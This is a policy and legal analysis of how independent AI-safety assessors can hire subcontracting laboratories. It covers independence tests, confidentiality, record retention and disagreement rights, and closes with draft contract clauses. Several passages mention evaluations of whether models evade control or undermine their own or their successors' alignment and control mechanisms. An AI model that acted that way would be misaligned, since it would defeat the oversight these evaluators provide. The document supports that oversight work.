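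Trade associations that opposed California's SB 813 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill (*SB 813*, 2026). Their members might have to pay for audits, so the claim should be discounted somewhat, but it is more accurate for audits of biological weapons risks than for audits of hiring software.

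### Ownership, money and free model access

The July bill requires an applicant for IVO status to show that it is independent of "the artificial intelligence industry", not only of the developer it will assess. The Under Secretary must also write rules requiring IVOs to report their funding sources and audit their own personnel and leadership for independence. Under section 5(d)(2), a subcontractor would have to follow those rules for its part of the work.

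That could be a serious problem for firms that test model behavior, because AI developers are their most obvious customers. If the Under Secretary applied the standard strictly, the most experienced firms would be the first to fail it. The bill requires "adequate" independence, which leaves some room to treat a firm with six competing AI clients differently from a firm with one.

Under Section 4(c)'s narrower rule for compliance audits, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Anthropic, a developer that would itself face assessment, proposed something similar in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, its proposal would bar an evaluator from having a financial interest in the developer and require the individuals involved to be free of major conflicts.

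Both rules address ownership better than financial dependence, since an evaluator that owns no shares in a developer may still get most of its income from that developer. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any given developer. That would address dependence more directly, but someone would have to set up the pool and decide who gets paid from it.

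The auditor should ask who owns the subcontractor and what else those owners hold. For example, a cloud computing company might own both a security firm and a large stake in the developer. The auditor should also ask each person on the team about their own shares, because a researcher who used to work for the developer may still hold some. Section 4(c) refers to the financial interests of "the third party", which may not include an employee's shares. A subcontractor owned by a rival developer is also unsuitable, because it has a motive to find fault and would learn a competitor's secrets.

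Free model access is harder to classify. The developer must give the IVO the access it needs for the assessment, so passing that access on for the same purpose is not a favor to the subcontractor. Credits that a laboratory can spend on its own research are different, because they save it money and the developer can stop them at any time. The bill's reporting rules cover "funding sources and revenue generation", and a firm could argue that free credits are neither. An auditor should still count them, valued at the developer's list price.

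### An invented revenue-share calculation

Suppose a biology laboratory has annual revenue of $5 million. An AI developer pays it $0.6 million directly for testing models before release. An IVO pays it $1.8 million for two six-month assessments of the same developer, other AI developers pay it $1 million, and the remaining $1.6 million comes from government grants and unrelated clients. The developer also gives the laboratory research credits worth $0.3 million, which don't appear in its revenue, so any calculation that includes the credits also adds them to the total.

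| What counts | Calculation ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payments from the developer | 0.6 ÷ 5.0 | 12% |
| Direct payments and credits | (0.6 + 0.3) ÷ (5.0 + 0.3) | 17% |
| Direct payments, credits and the IVO's fees | (0.6 + 0.3 + 1.8) ÷ 5.3 | 51% |
| All of the above and payments from other AI developers | (0.6 + 0.3 + 1.8 + 1.0) ÷ 5.3 | 70% |

Under EU rules on financial audits, an auditor that gets more than 15 percent of its fees from one listed company for three years in a row must raise the matter with that company's audit committee. If the July bill's regulations set a limit at the same figure, the laboratory would exceed it only if the credits were included.

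The 17 percent figure is the best guide to how much pressure the developer can apply, because it covers the money the developer can withdraw on its own. The 51 percent figure includes money that the developer ultimately provides but the IVO controls. A strict cap on that share would exclude many small laboratories, since each new assessment would make them look more dependent. The laboratory should still disclose the share to the signing partner, because the developer can indirectly end the laboratory's subcontract by changing its IVO. The 70 percent figure matters if the Under Secretary takes independence from the whole industry literally.

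In this case, the laboratory could give up the direct work and the credits while it is a subcontractor. It would lose $0.6 million in revenue and have to pay for its own research access, so the IVO might have to offer a higher fee.

### Former employees and reviews of one's own work

The July bill makes a conflict between two roles likely, because developers also hire their own outside evaluators under section 4(a). Few laboratories have the right skills, so the one that did the developer's original biology tests may also be the IVO's first choice as a subcontractor, in which case it would be reviewing its own work.

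A California law enacted on 9 September 2026 bars a registered auditor from evaluating anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company under audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An IVO could apply the same rule to its subcontractors. The laboratory might still test a new model, but the IVO's own biologist or a different laboratory would review the earlier tests.

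The law also restricts job moves between auditors and the companies they audit. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People conducting the audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part. The 2025 version would also have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law doesn't include that ban, so a tester could accept a job with the developer soon after finishing.

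An IVO could restore the 12-month ban through its subcontracts, but some specialists would then turn the work down because AI developers are among their most likely future employers. California courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs. It may be more practical to require the subcontractor's staff to report any approach from the developer, and to have someone else recheck the findings of anyone who is approached.

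### What the licence plan discloses

The licence plan in section 3(c) of the July bill describes each subcontractor's technical qualifications, so the Under Secretary would in effect review their competence when approving the plan. An expert panel could advise on whether a biology laboratory's staff and methods were good enough.

The plan gives less information about the subcontractor's independence. Section 3(c) requires a finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, but not that the subcontractor is. The plan doesn't have to list the subcontractor's owners or sources of income unless the regulations require it. An approved plan could therefore name a laboratory with the finances in the example without the Under Secretary seeing the 51 percent figure.

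Even if its plan were approved, an IVO would still have to repeat the conflict check on a subcontractor before each engagement. An IVO applies for a licence once and may then work for several developers, and a subcontractor with no ties to one of them may earn a third of its income from another.

### Replacing a subcontractor during the licence

Suppose an AI developer buys the IVO's subcontracted biology laboratory four months after the IVO gets its licence. The IVO has to find a replacement, but sections 3 and 5 of the July bill contain no procedure for changing a subcontractor named in the plan. The IVO would have to infer the likely consequences from the findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence.

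One ground for revoking the licence is that the IVO's plan "is materially misleading or inaccurate". A plan that still names the old laboratory is inaccurate, and the present tense suggests that a plan must stay accurate after the licence is granted. Another ground is that the IVO fails to adhere to its plan, but only if this materially impairs its ability to do its job, which switching to an equally good laboratory should not do. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a material change compromises the IVO's independence from the industry, so the IVO has a strong reason to stop using the laboratory after the sale.

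Not disclosing the change is therefore riskier for the IVO than making it. The safest course is to send the Under Secretary an amended plan, with the new laboratory's qualifications, before the laboratory starts work. The Under Secretary could create a procedure for such amendments under the general power to write the rules needed to run the licensing system.

There is a good argument for requiring approval of each replacement subcontractor, because an IVO could otherwise get its licence by naming a famous laboratory and then switch to a cheap one. However, approval takes time, and section 5(f) requires a report at least every six months, with no extension for an IVO that has lost a subcontractor. A short notice period, during which the Under Secretary could object, would probably be enough.

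In its original plan, an IVO can also name a reserve laboratory for each specialist field. If no reserve is available, the IVO must still submit its report on time and describe the missing biology tests as a limitation. That is better than rushing a new laboratory through two weeks of testing and presenting the result as complete.

### Does the subcontractor need its own licence?

Section 5(d)(2) requires a subcontractor, for the work it performs, to comply with "every obligation under this section" that applies to the IVO. The licensing requirement is in the same section, at 5(c), so a literal reading could mean that a biology laboratory needs an IVO licence to test one model for an IVO.

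The rest of the bill makes that reading unlikely. Section 5(c) applies to anyone "seeking to act as an IVO", and a laboratory that performs part of an assessment isn't trying to do that. Section 5(d)(1) lets an IVO hire "an organization with specialized expertise", though the drafters could have written "another IVO". The plan must also describe a subcontractor's qualifications, which would be mostly redundant if the Under Secretary had already licensed the subcontractor.

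Requiring subcontractors to hold a separate licence would also defeat the purpose of the clause. A licence applicant's plan must include methods for assessing a developer's governance and risk monitoring, which a biology laboratory has no reason to develop. A laboratory that had to become a complete audit firm to get a licence would no longer be the kind of specialist that section 5(d) was meant to make available.

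A subcontractor probably needs no licence as long as the IVO reaches the overall conclusion. Since the laboratory would have no licence for the Under Secretary to revoke, officials would control it mostly through the IVO's licence. Before starting work, a cautious laboratory might still ask the IVO to get the Under Secretary's written confirmation that no licence is needed.

### Article 33 of the EU AI Act

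EU law answers several of these questions directly for notified bodies. The EU AI Act's *Article 33* has four paragraphs:

1. If a notified body subcontracts specific tasks or uses a subsidiary, it must ensure that the other firm meets the requirements in Article 31. It must also inform the notifying authority, the national authority that oversees notified bodies.
2. The notified body takes full responsibility for the tasks that its subcontractors and subsidiaries perform.
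3. It may subcontract activities or give them to a subsidiary only if the provider, the Act's term for the developer, agrees. It must publish a list of its subsidiaries.
4. It must keep the documents on the other firm's qualifications and work available to the notifying authority for five years after the subcontracting ends.

Article 31 requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, employ enough qualified staff and protect confidential information. They also need suitable cybersecurity and, in most cases, liability insurance.

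Article 33 applies those requirements to the subcontractor as a firm, whereas the July bill passes on only the duties connected with the subcontracted work. A university laboratory hired for one test might therefore have more trouble qualifying in the EU than under the July bill. However, Article 33 requires the notified body to ensure that the subcontractor complies, while the July bill makes the subcontractor itself subject to the rules.

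Article 33 requires the notified body to inform the authority when it uses a subcontractor, but not to wait for approval. This suits an urgent replacement better than a full review would, but the authority may not learn of a poor choice until the work is under way.

The developer's right to refuse a subcontractor is the most questionable part of the article. A developer has a legitimate interest in who sees its secrets, and it may know about a conflict that the notified body missed. But it could also use the right to keep out a laboratory with a record of finding problems. The July bill gives the developer no such right, but it does let the developer impose reasonable security protocols on an IVO, and a developer could try to use these to make a particular laboratory's work impractical. An IVO could reduce the risk by inviting written objections on grounds of conflict or security and then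 deciding itself.

This is Article 33 as the EU adopted it in 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act in July 2026, so a notified body should check both articles in the amended text before drafting a contract. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes. The amendments don't change the definition of a notified body. The amended Act also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where other product laws make some AI Act requirements unnecessary. That power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can't use it to relax the subcontracting rules.

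### Testing each firm or the whole team

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year, and the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets the detailed rules. The regulation defines the auditing organization to include any subcontractors, so the Act's requirements on independence, expertise and professional ethics apply to them without a separate pass-through clause. For example, the Act bars an auditor that sold other services on the same subject to the audited company in the previous 12 months, so a lead auditor can't give the work to a subcontractor that did.

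Treating the firms as one organization works well for assessing expertise. A lead auditor doesn't need expertise in biology if the laboratory has it, and the laboratory doesn't need to understand corporate governance. California's AB 1405 similarly requires the individuals assigned to an audit to "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills.

However, assessing a team's skills as a whole can miss a weak member. A team may have the right skills because it includes an excellent biologist, but that biologist may spend the whole assessment managing the project while a junior colleague with no laboratory experience runs the biology tests. The auditor therefore needs to check that each person can do their assigned task.

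Averaging is even more misleading for independence, so each firm has to pass the independence test by itself. Suppose that the lead auditor in the invented $6 million assessment gets 2 percent of its revenue from the developer, the cyber subcontractor 5 percent and the biology subcontractor 51 percent. Weighted by their fees of $3.9 million, $1.2 million and $0.9 million, the team's average is about 10 percent. The team would look safe on that average, even though every biology finding in the report would come from a firm that gets more than half its revenue from the developer.

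Testing each firm separately doesn't reveal risks that fall between the firms' specialties, such as the theft of unpublished pathogen research in the $6 million example. It can also be too strict if it requires a small specialist to have all the resources of a lead auditor. An IVO should therefore check independence firm by firm and competence task by task, then compare the team's combined skills with the list of judgments the report needs.

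### Do California's laws cover subcontractors?

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on the same day in September 2026, and neither mentions subcontractors. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered AI audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model that are necessary to comply with state law.

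The law's definition of an AI auditor could cover a subcontractor working for a lead auditor. CalMatters gives that definition as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system "on behalf of a third party". A security company that tests the controls on a developer's model weights is probably conducting part of a covered audit if state law requires those controls. A laboratory that only measures how much a model knows about pathogens has a better argument that it doesn't need to register, because it tests the model, not a control. That argument is much weaker if the laboratory also tests the filters that block dangerous answers.

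Registration isn't especially demanding. The firm pays a fee and provides a short description of its services, the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. It must update this information within 90 days of a material change. A subcontractor that is unsure whether the definition covers it may find it easier to register than to argue the point.

Even if the subcontractor doesn't register, some of the lead auditor's duties may extend to its staff. The 12-month rule on former employees applies to anyone the auditor assigns to the audit, and the rule against seeking a job with the company applies to anyone conducting the audit. But licensed accounting firms that follow their own professional standards don't have to meet the law's independence rules. This exemption lists a firm's partners, owners and employees, but not its subcontractors. An accounting firm and the laboratory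 it hires could therefore be under different conflict rules in the same audit.

The other law, SB 813, allows a state agency to designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The designation is voluntary, and a California IVO would not be an IVO under the federal bill. The law takes effect on 1 January (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), and the agency then has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria.

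According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO is "employing or otherwise engaging personnel with sufficient technical expertise". An auditor could probably use outside specialists to meet that criterion. The auditor would have to report changes to its application information once a year, so the agency might not learn for many months that a subcontractor named in the application had been replaced.

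An earlier version came closer to testing a team as a whole. The California Legislature's *SB 813* analysis describes a definition that would have let an academic consortium or a multistakeholder partnership become an IVO. The enacted definition covers partnerships, academic institutions and nonprofits but no longer mentions consortia. A lead auditor and its specialists could still form a partnership and apply together, but firms working under ordinary subcontracts would have to rely on the lead auditor's designation.

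## Passing confidentiality, security and record-keeping duties to the subcontractor

A laboratory subcontracted to test an unreleased model will learn things the developer wants to keep secret, such as how capable the model is, when it will come out and how its safeguards work. The developer will normally make the auditor promise to protect that information before handing it over, so the auditor needs to bind the laboratory to the same duty.

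### Who can enforce the duty

Either a statute or a flow-down clause in the subcontract can impose a duty of confidentiality on the laboratory. Section 5(d)(2) of the July FRONTIER Act is meant to do so. The choice matters most when the laboratory breaks the duty, because it determines who can then take action.

Under an ordinary flow-down clause, only the IVO can sue the laboratory, but there are two common ways to give the developer a direct claim. The laboratory can sign a nondisclosure agreement with the developer, or the subcontract can name the developer as a third-party beneficiary, which lets it sue even though it isn't a party to the contract. The nondisclosure agreement is simpler to enforce, but the developer can refuse to sign it or add its own terms. If the subcontract names the developer as a beneficiary, the IVO and the laboratory decide the wording.

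The July U.S. House of Representatives bill provides limited ways to enforce these duties. Section 5(p) sets civil penalties for developers but none for IVOs or their subcontractors, so officials would have to rely mostly on the threat to the IVO's licence. The bill also doesn't give the developer a right to sue over a breach of section 5(d)(2), and federal courts rarely infer such a right from a statute that doesn't state it.

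It is also unclear which confidentiality duty the laboratory would inherit. Section 5(d)(2) mentions "confidentiality" requirements, but section 5 contains no general rule that an IVO must keep secrets. Section 5(e)(2) only lets the developer impose confidentiality terms on the IVO. Unless the Under Secretary writes a general rule, the laboratory would inherit whatever terms the developer imposed, and it could argue that a private company's terms are not an "obligation under this section". That argument would probably fail because section 5 gives the developer the power to impose them, but an IVO still shouldn't rely on the statute alone.

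### A leak under each route

Suppose a researcher at the laboratory tells a friend at a rival AI company how an unreleased model scored on a virology test and when the developer plans to release it. The rival brings its own launch forward, and the developer loses customers.

If the laboratory is bound only by a flow-down clause, a leak breaches its contract with the IVO, whose own loss may be small. The developer loses much more but must claim against the IVO, which then has to recover the money from the laboratory. If the laboratory is bound only by section 5(d)(2), the Under Secretary can threaten the IVO's licence, which punishes the IVO for the laboratory's leak, and the developer gets no compensation.

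The developer may also have a claim under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets a company sue someone who discloses a trade secret knowing that it came with a duty of secrecy. The researcher's conversation is probably covered if the score and the release date are trade secrets. The claim would be weaker if the laboratory left a server unprotected and a thief copied the test transcripts, because the laboratory disclosed nothing. Contract terms on security are therefore most useful against carelessness.

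METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, described two attacks on it from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. If a subcontract defined a breach as the loss of confidential information, the subcontractor wouldn't have to tell anyone about incidents like these.

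### Rules from data protection, health care and defense

Three established sets of rules deal with the same problem. The first, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), binds subcontractors through both statute and contract. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28(4) requires a processor that hires another processor to bind it to the same data protection obligations, by contract or another binding legal act. If the second processor fails to meet them, the first stays fully liable to the controller. Because the second company is itself a processor, the GDPR also requires it to secure the data, and regulators can fine it directly.

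US health-privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) rely more on statute. A company that handles patient records for a hospital is the hospital's "business associate". Since 2013, the definition has included a subcontractor that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient information for another business associate. The duties therefore apply to every subcontractor that handles the information, however far down the chain. Each company must also have a written contract with the subcontractor it hires, but the hospital needs one only with the company it hires directly.

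The US defense clause DFARS 252.204-7012 passes duties to subcontractors mainly by contract. A contractor must copy the clause into any subcontract that involves "covered defense information", changing only the names of the parties. The copied text includes this requirement, so the clause also reaches further subcontractors. The subcontractor must report a cyber incident directly to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery, even though the two have no contract with each other. The subcontractor gives the incident number to the company that hired it only after reporting, so that company can't delay the report.

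| | How the duty reaches the subcontractor | Who can act against the subcontractor | Who must hear about a breach | What happens to the data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Regulation and required contract | Regulators and the company that hired it | The controller, usually through the first processor, without undue delay | Deletion or return, unless the law requires storage |
| HIPAA rules | Regulation and required contract | Federal and state officials and the company that hired it | The company that hired it, within 60 days at most | Return or destruction if feasible; otherwise continued protection |
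| DFARS clause | Required contract | Mainly the company that hired it | The Pentagon, within 72 hours | No general rule, but images of affected systems must survive for 90 days after a report |
| July FRONTIER Act | Statute | No one expressly; officials can act through the IVO's licence | No rule specifically for subcontractors | At least five years' retention of supporting materials |

The health-privacy rules are the best starting point for AI assessments because their duties cover any subcontractor that holds the protected information. The July bill covers only those that perform part of the assessment, which leaves out a company that just stores the IVO's files. The health rules' 60-day limit for reporting a breach would be far too slow for a stolen model, though, and the defense clause sets a better deadline. Article 28 of the GDPR is less suitable in one respect, because it requires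 the controller's written authorization before a processor hires another. That requirement is reasonable when a company chooses who handles its payroll, but in an AI assessment it would give the developer some control over who assesses it.

### Does the right of access pass down?

Section 5(e)(1) of the July bill gives the IVO access to whatever is reasonably necessary for the assessment. On the narrow reading of "stand in the place of", the laboratory takes on the IVO's duties but has no right of access of its own.

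The laboratory may not need its own right of access. If the biology tests require a version of the model without safeguards and the IVO has lawfully subcontracted those tests, the laboratory's use of that version is reasonably necessary for the assessment. The IVO can request the access in its own name and ask the developer to provide it to the laboratory. A developer that refused would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating section 5(e).

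Under this arrangement, every request has to come from the IVO. If the laboratory discovers halfway through a test that it needs another document, it may lose days waiting for someone at the IVO to ask for it. The IVO can avoid most of the delay by authorizing a named person at the laboratory to make requests on its behalf.

The developer can still impose reasonable security and confidentiality terms on the laboratory under Section 5(e)(2), provided they are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Section 4(c)(1) gives the developer more freedom in a compliance audit. It may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. It may justify these measures by national security or public safety as well as trade secrets.

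A very large developer needs both reviews, so it may offer the IVO the agreement it already uses for compliance audits. The IVO should check each term against the narrower standard. Requiring the laboratory to use the developer's computers in a locked room could meet that standard if the material is sensitive enough. A total ban on notes probably wouldn't, because the laboratory couldn't keep the records the bill requires of it. A rule that stopped the laboratory from discussing its results with the IVO probably wouldn't meet the standard either.

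Section 5(e)(2) also leaves out some information that needs protection. A transcript that explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily may be dangerous without containing any trade secret. The IVO and the laboratory should therefore set their own rules for such material, even if the developer doesn't ask for them. The laboratory should also keep a log of requests that the developer refused or delayed, because the IVO will need it to describe limitations in the report.

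### Deleting data and keeping it for five years

Nondisclosure agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy everything when the work ends. But section 5(l) of the July bill requires an IVO to keep an unredacted copy of each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years after the assessment is complete. Section 5(d)(2) appears to extend this duty to a subcontractor's records of its own work, so a subcontractor could break the law by destroying those records as its nondisclosure agreement requires.

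A court shouldn't enforce a contract term that requires a company to destroy records it must legally keep, but a laboratory might destroy them before it learns of the legal duty. The GDPR avoids this conflict by requiring deletion or return unless EU or national law requires storage. Under the health-privacy rules, a business associate that can't feasibly return or destroy information must keep protecting it and use it only for the purposes that prevent its return or destruction. A subcontract for AI testing should include both provisions.

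The July bill doesn't define the materials that support a report. They should include the test plan, prompts, model's answers, scores and laboratory's notes. They should also include tests that the laboratory discarded, since a later reviewer may want to know whether it left out inconvenient results. As soon as the work ends, the laboratory can delete its access keys and any unrelated business plans that its staff saw.

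The bill also leaves open whether the laboratory must hold its own copy. The wording suggests it must, because the laboratory takes on the IVO's duty for its own work. A laboratory could argue that a complete copy at the IVO serves the same purpose, and guarding another company's secrets for five years is expensive for a small organization. It is safer for the IVO to hold a full copy and the laboratory to keep an encrypted copy of its own records off its everyday network.

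Leaving the only copy with the developer would be a mistake, since the developer would then control the evidence about itself. If the developer won't let certain files leave its building, the laboratory can at least record a cryptographic hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash shows whether the developer changed a transcript, but it can't restore a deleted one.

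The end of the retention period depends on when the assessment is complete, which is hard to determine when assessment is "ongoing". Suppose the laboratory finishes on 30 June 2028 and the IVO signs its report on 31 August. Counting from the report, the laboratory must keep its records until at least 31 August 2033. If the IVO relies on the same tests in its next report, on 28 February 2029, the laboratory should keep them until 28 February 2034 to be safe. The IVO therefore has to tell the laboratory whenever it reuses old results.

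Section 5(n) requires the developer and the IVO to give the Under Secretary and the Attorney General unredacted supporting materials on request, and this duty also appears to pass to the laboratory. Many nondisclosure agreements let a recipient answer an official demand only after notifying the company whose information it holds. That could alert a developer under investigation, so the subcontract should let the laboratory answer without notice. Section 5(r) exempts materials disclosed to the Under Secretary from public records requests but doesn't mention the Attorney General. A laboratory that sends files to the Attorney General should mark them confidential and rely on the general exemption for trade secrets.

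The civil penalties for developers do not cover breaches of the retention or government access duties, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to order a developer to comply. An IVO that fails in either duty could lose its licence, so it has more reason than the developer to keep complete records.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Recent agreements show which terms developers will accept without a statute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and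 workspace and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR had previously worked under stricter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report.

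Deeper access came with much heavier redaction. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

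METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers had limited means of judging who was right.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The protocols also cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution and discussions with employees.

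The two pilots differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the partners credible and their investigations valuable but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

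These terms could change with the next contract. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### If an embedded evaluator became a subcontractor

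Suppose an IVO licensed under the July bill hired METR to test whether Anthropic's models could evade control. METR's contract would be with the IVO, and METR's right to publish under its agreement with Anthropic wouldn't automatically cover the new work. METR's findings would go into the IVO's report, which Anthropic would publish in redacted form.

Government officials would see more than they do now, because the Under Secretary would receive the full report. Anthropic could redact the public version only as far as reasonably necessary for purposes listed in section 5(m), such as protecting trade secrets or national security. The public version would have to include a description of the redactions and the reasons for them. The Under Secretary could review a redaction if federal or participating state officials thought it too broad. Information that could help rival developers would often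 count as a trade secret, so the public might not learn much more than it does under the present agreement.

A developer would have to give an IVO whatever access was reasonably necessary for as long as the assessment continued, whereas OpenAI could set the scope and length of Apollo Research's pilot. Apollo Research would benefit from this requirement only for the work that the IVO gave it.

Even if the conflict checks allowed a firm to do both jobs at once, confidentiality could still restrict what it used in the assessment. If a METR researcher working inside Anthropic saw an alarming test result that Anthropic hadn't given the IVO, the embedded agreement might prevent METR from using it in the assessment. The IVO could demand the result under section 5(e)(1), but only if it knew the result existed. Before hiring such a firm, the IVO should get the developer's written consent for the firm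 to share anything relevant to the assessment.

### When a subcontractor disagrees

Confidentiality terms written to protect a developer's secrets can also hide a dispute between the auditor and its subcontractor. Suppose a laboratory concludes that a model gives substantial help with a pathogen, and the IVO leaves this out of the report because it thinks the tests were unrealistic. If the subcontract forbids the laboratory to discuss its work with anyone but the IVO, the Under Secretary may never learn that the biologists who ran the tests disagree. Section 5(o) of the July bill prohibits an IVO from knowingly making a material omission, but the subcontract would forbid the people best able to prove the omission from telling the Under Secretary about it.

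A developer can also have evidence removed from a report without changing the assessor's conclusions. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing the dangers of gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. To show how OpenAI had responded to a request for clearer danger thresholds, METR compared the company's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers such drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a way to check whether OpenAI had acted on METR's advice.

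The July bill gives a dissenting laboratory little protection and has no whistleblower clause. Section 5(p) would let an IVO refer violations to the Attorney General, but this is a permission, so on the narrow reading it probably doesn't pass to a subcontractor. Section 4(g) would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model, but a dispute over how much a model helps with a pathogen wouldn't ordinarily qualify.

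The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That might help a researcher at the laboratory, but an IVO may make a bad scientific judgment without breaking any law. The health-privacy rules go further and allow a business associate to disclose patient information to an oversight agency if the associate believes in good faith that a hospital's conduct is unlawful or violates professional standards.

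The most important exception to the confidentiality terms is therefore the subcontractor's right to speak to the licensing authority about any part of the assessment without asking or telling the IVO or the developer. This right should cover professional disagreements as well as suspected violations. It puts few additional secrets at risk, because the authority's officials can lawfully demand the same records from the IVO.

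A right to speak publicly needs tighter limits. Apollo Research's agreement lets it explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted document and publicly assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. A subcontracted laboratory could similarly be allowed to say that it took part, whether it agrees with the report's account of its work, and whether redactions affect that judgment.

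An IVO might fear that a laboratory with a weak argument would use this right to damage the IVO's reputation, so the IVO should have a chance to answer before the laboratory publishes anything. A developer might fear that the laboratory would reveal secrets while explaining its position, so the developer should have a short, fixed period in which to remove specific secrets. Neither should be able to stop the laboratory from disclosing that there was a disagreement.

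### Draft clauses for the subcontract

The following wording is for an IVO that hires a laboratory under the July bill. A lawyer would need to adapt it, but it covers the main points.

| Subject | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The laboratory may use the developer's information only for its part of the assessment. It may not use the information to train AI models, advise other clients, trade shares or place bets. It may reuse its own general methods. |
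| Secure premises | The laboratory may handle the information only at the listed sites and on the listed computers. The IVO may inspect both. |
| Named staff | Only the people listed in this contract may see the information. The IVO must approve additions, and the laboratory must end a person's access on the day that person leaves the project. |
| Breach notice | The laboratory must tell the IVO and the developer within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorized access to the information or finds a weakness that exposed it. It need not wait until it knows the cause. |
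| Return of data | When its work ends, the laboratory must return or destroy the information, except records that the law requires it to keep. It must protect those records and may use them only to meet legal duties or answer questions about the assessment. |
| Reports to government | Nothing in this or any related agreement prevents the laboratory or its staff from giving the Under Secretary or the Attorney General information about the assessment. They need no permission and need not notify anyone. |
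| Second-tier subcontractors | The laboratory may not give the information to another company, including a cloud or AI service, without the IVO's written consent. The other company must first accept these terms, including this one. |
| Disagreement | The laboratory may publicly state whether it agrees with the report's account of its work and whether redactions affect its answer. The IVO has 14 days to respond first, and the developer may use the same period to remove specific secrets. |
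| Developer's rights | The developer may enforce the terms on use, security, staff, breaches, return and further subcontracting directly against the laboratory. It may not use them to restrict reports to government or statements of disagreement. |

The detailed schedules on staff and security could draw on METR's practices. METR (2026) lets only the researchers on an evaluation generate or see a non-public model's answers, and they refer to the model by an animal codename. METR trains new employees with mock questions, because people can give secrets away in conversation. Even denying that METR has access to a certain model can help an outsider work out which one it does have. METR also warns staff about sensitive names in calendar entries, which may appear on screens outside meeting rooms.

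METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of its security controls at one point in time. It doesn't show that the controls worked over several months, so an IVO should also ask for test results or inspect the controls itself.

The wording on breaches covers the weakness that METR discovered in May, but it doesn't require a report every time a stranger scans a public website. Most systems on the internet receive such scans constantly, and a developer that got a notice for each one would soon stop reading the notices.

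The term on second-tier subcontractors mentions AI services because a laboratory may want a model to grade thousands of test transcripts. Using a rival developer's model could send the assessed company's secrets to a competitor. The laboratory could run a grading model on its own computers, or the IVO could approve a service that keeps no copies. The IVO's approval may not be enough if the outside company makes scientific judgments, because section 5(d)(1) permits only an IVO to subcontract portions of an assessment.

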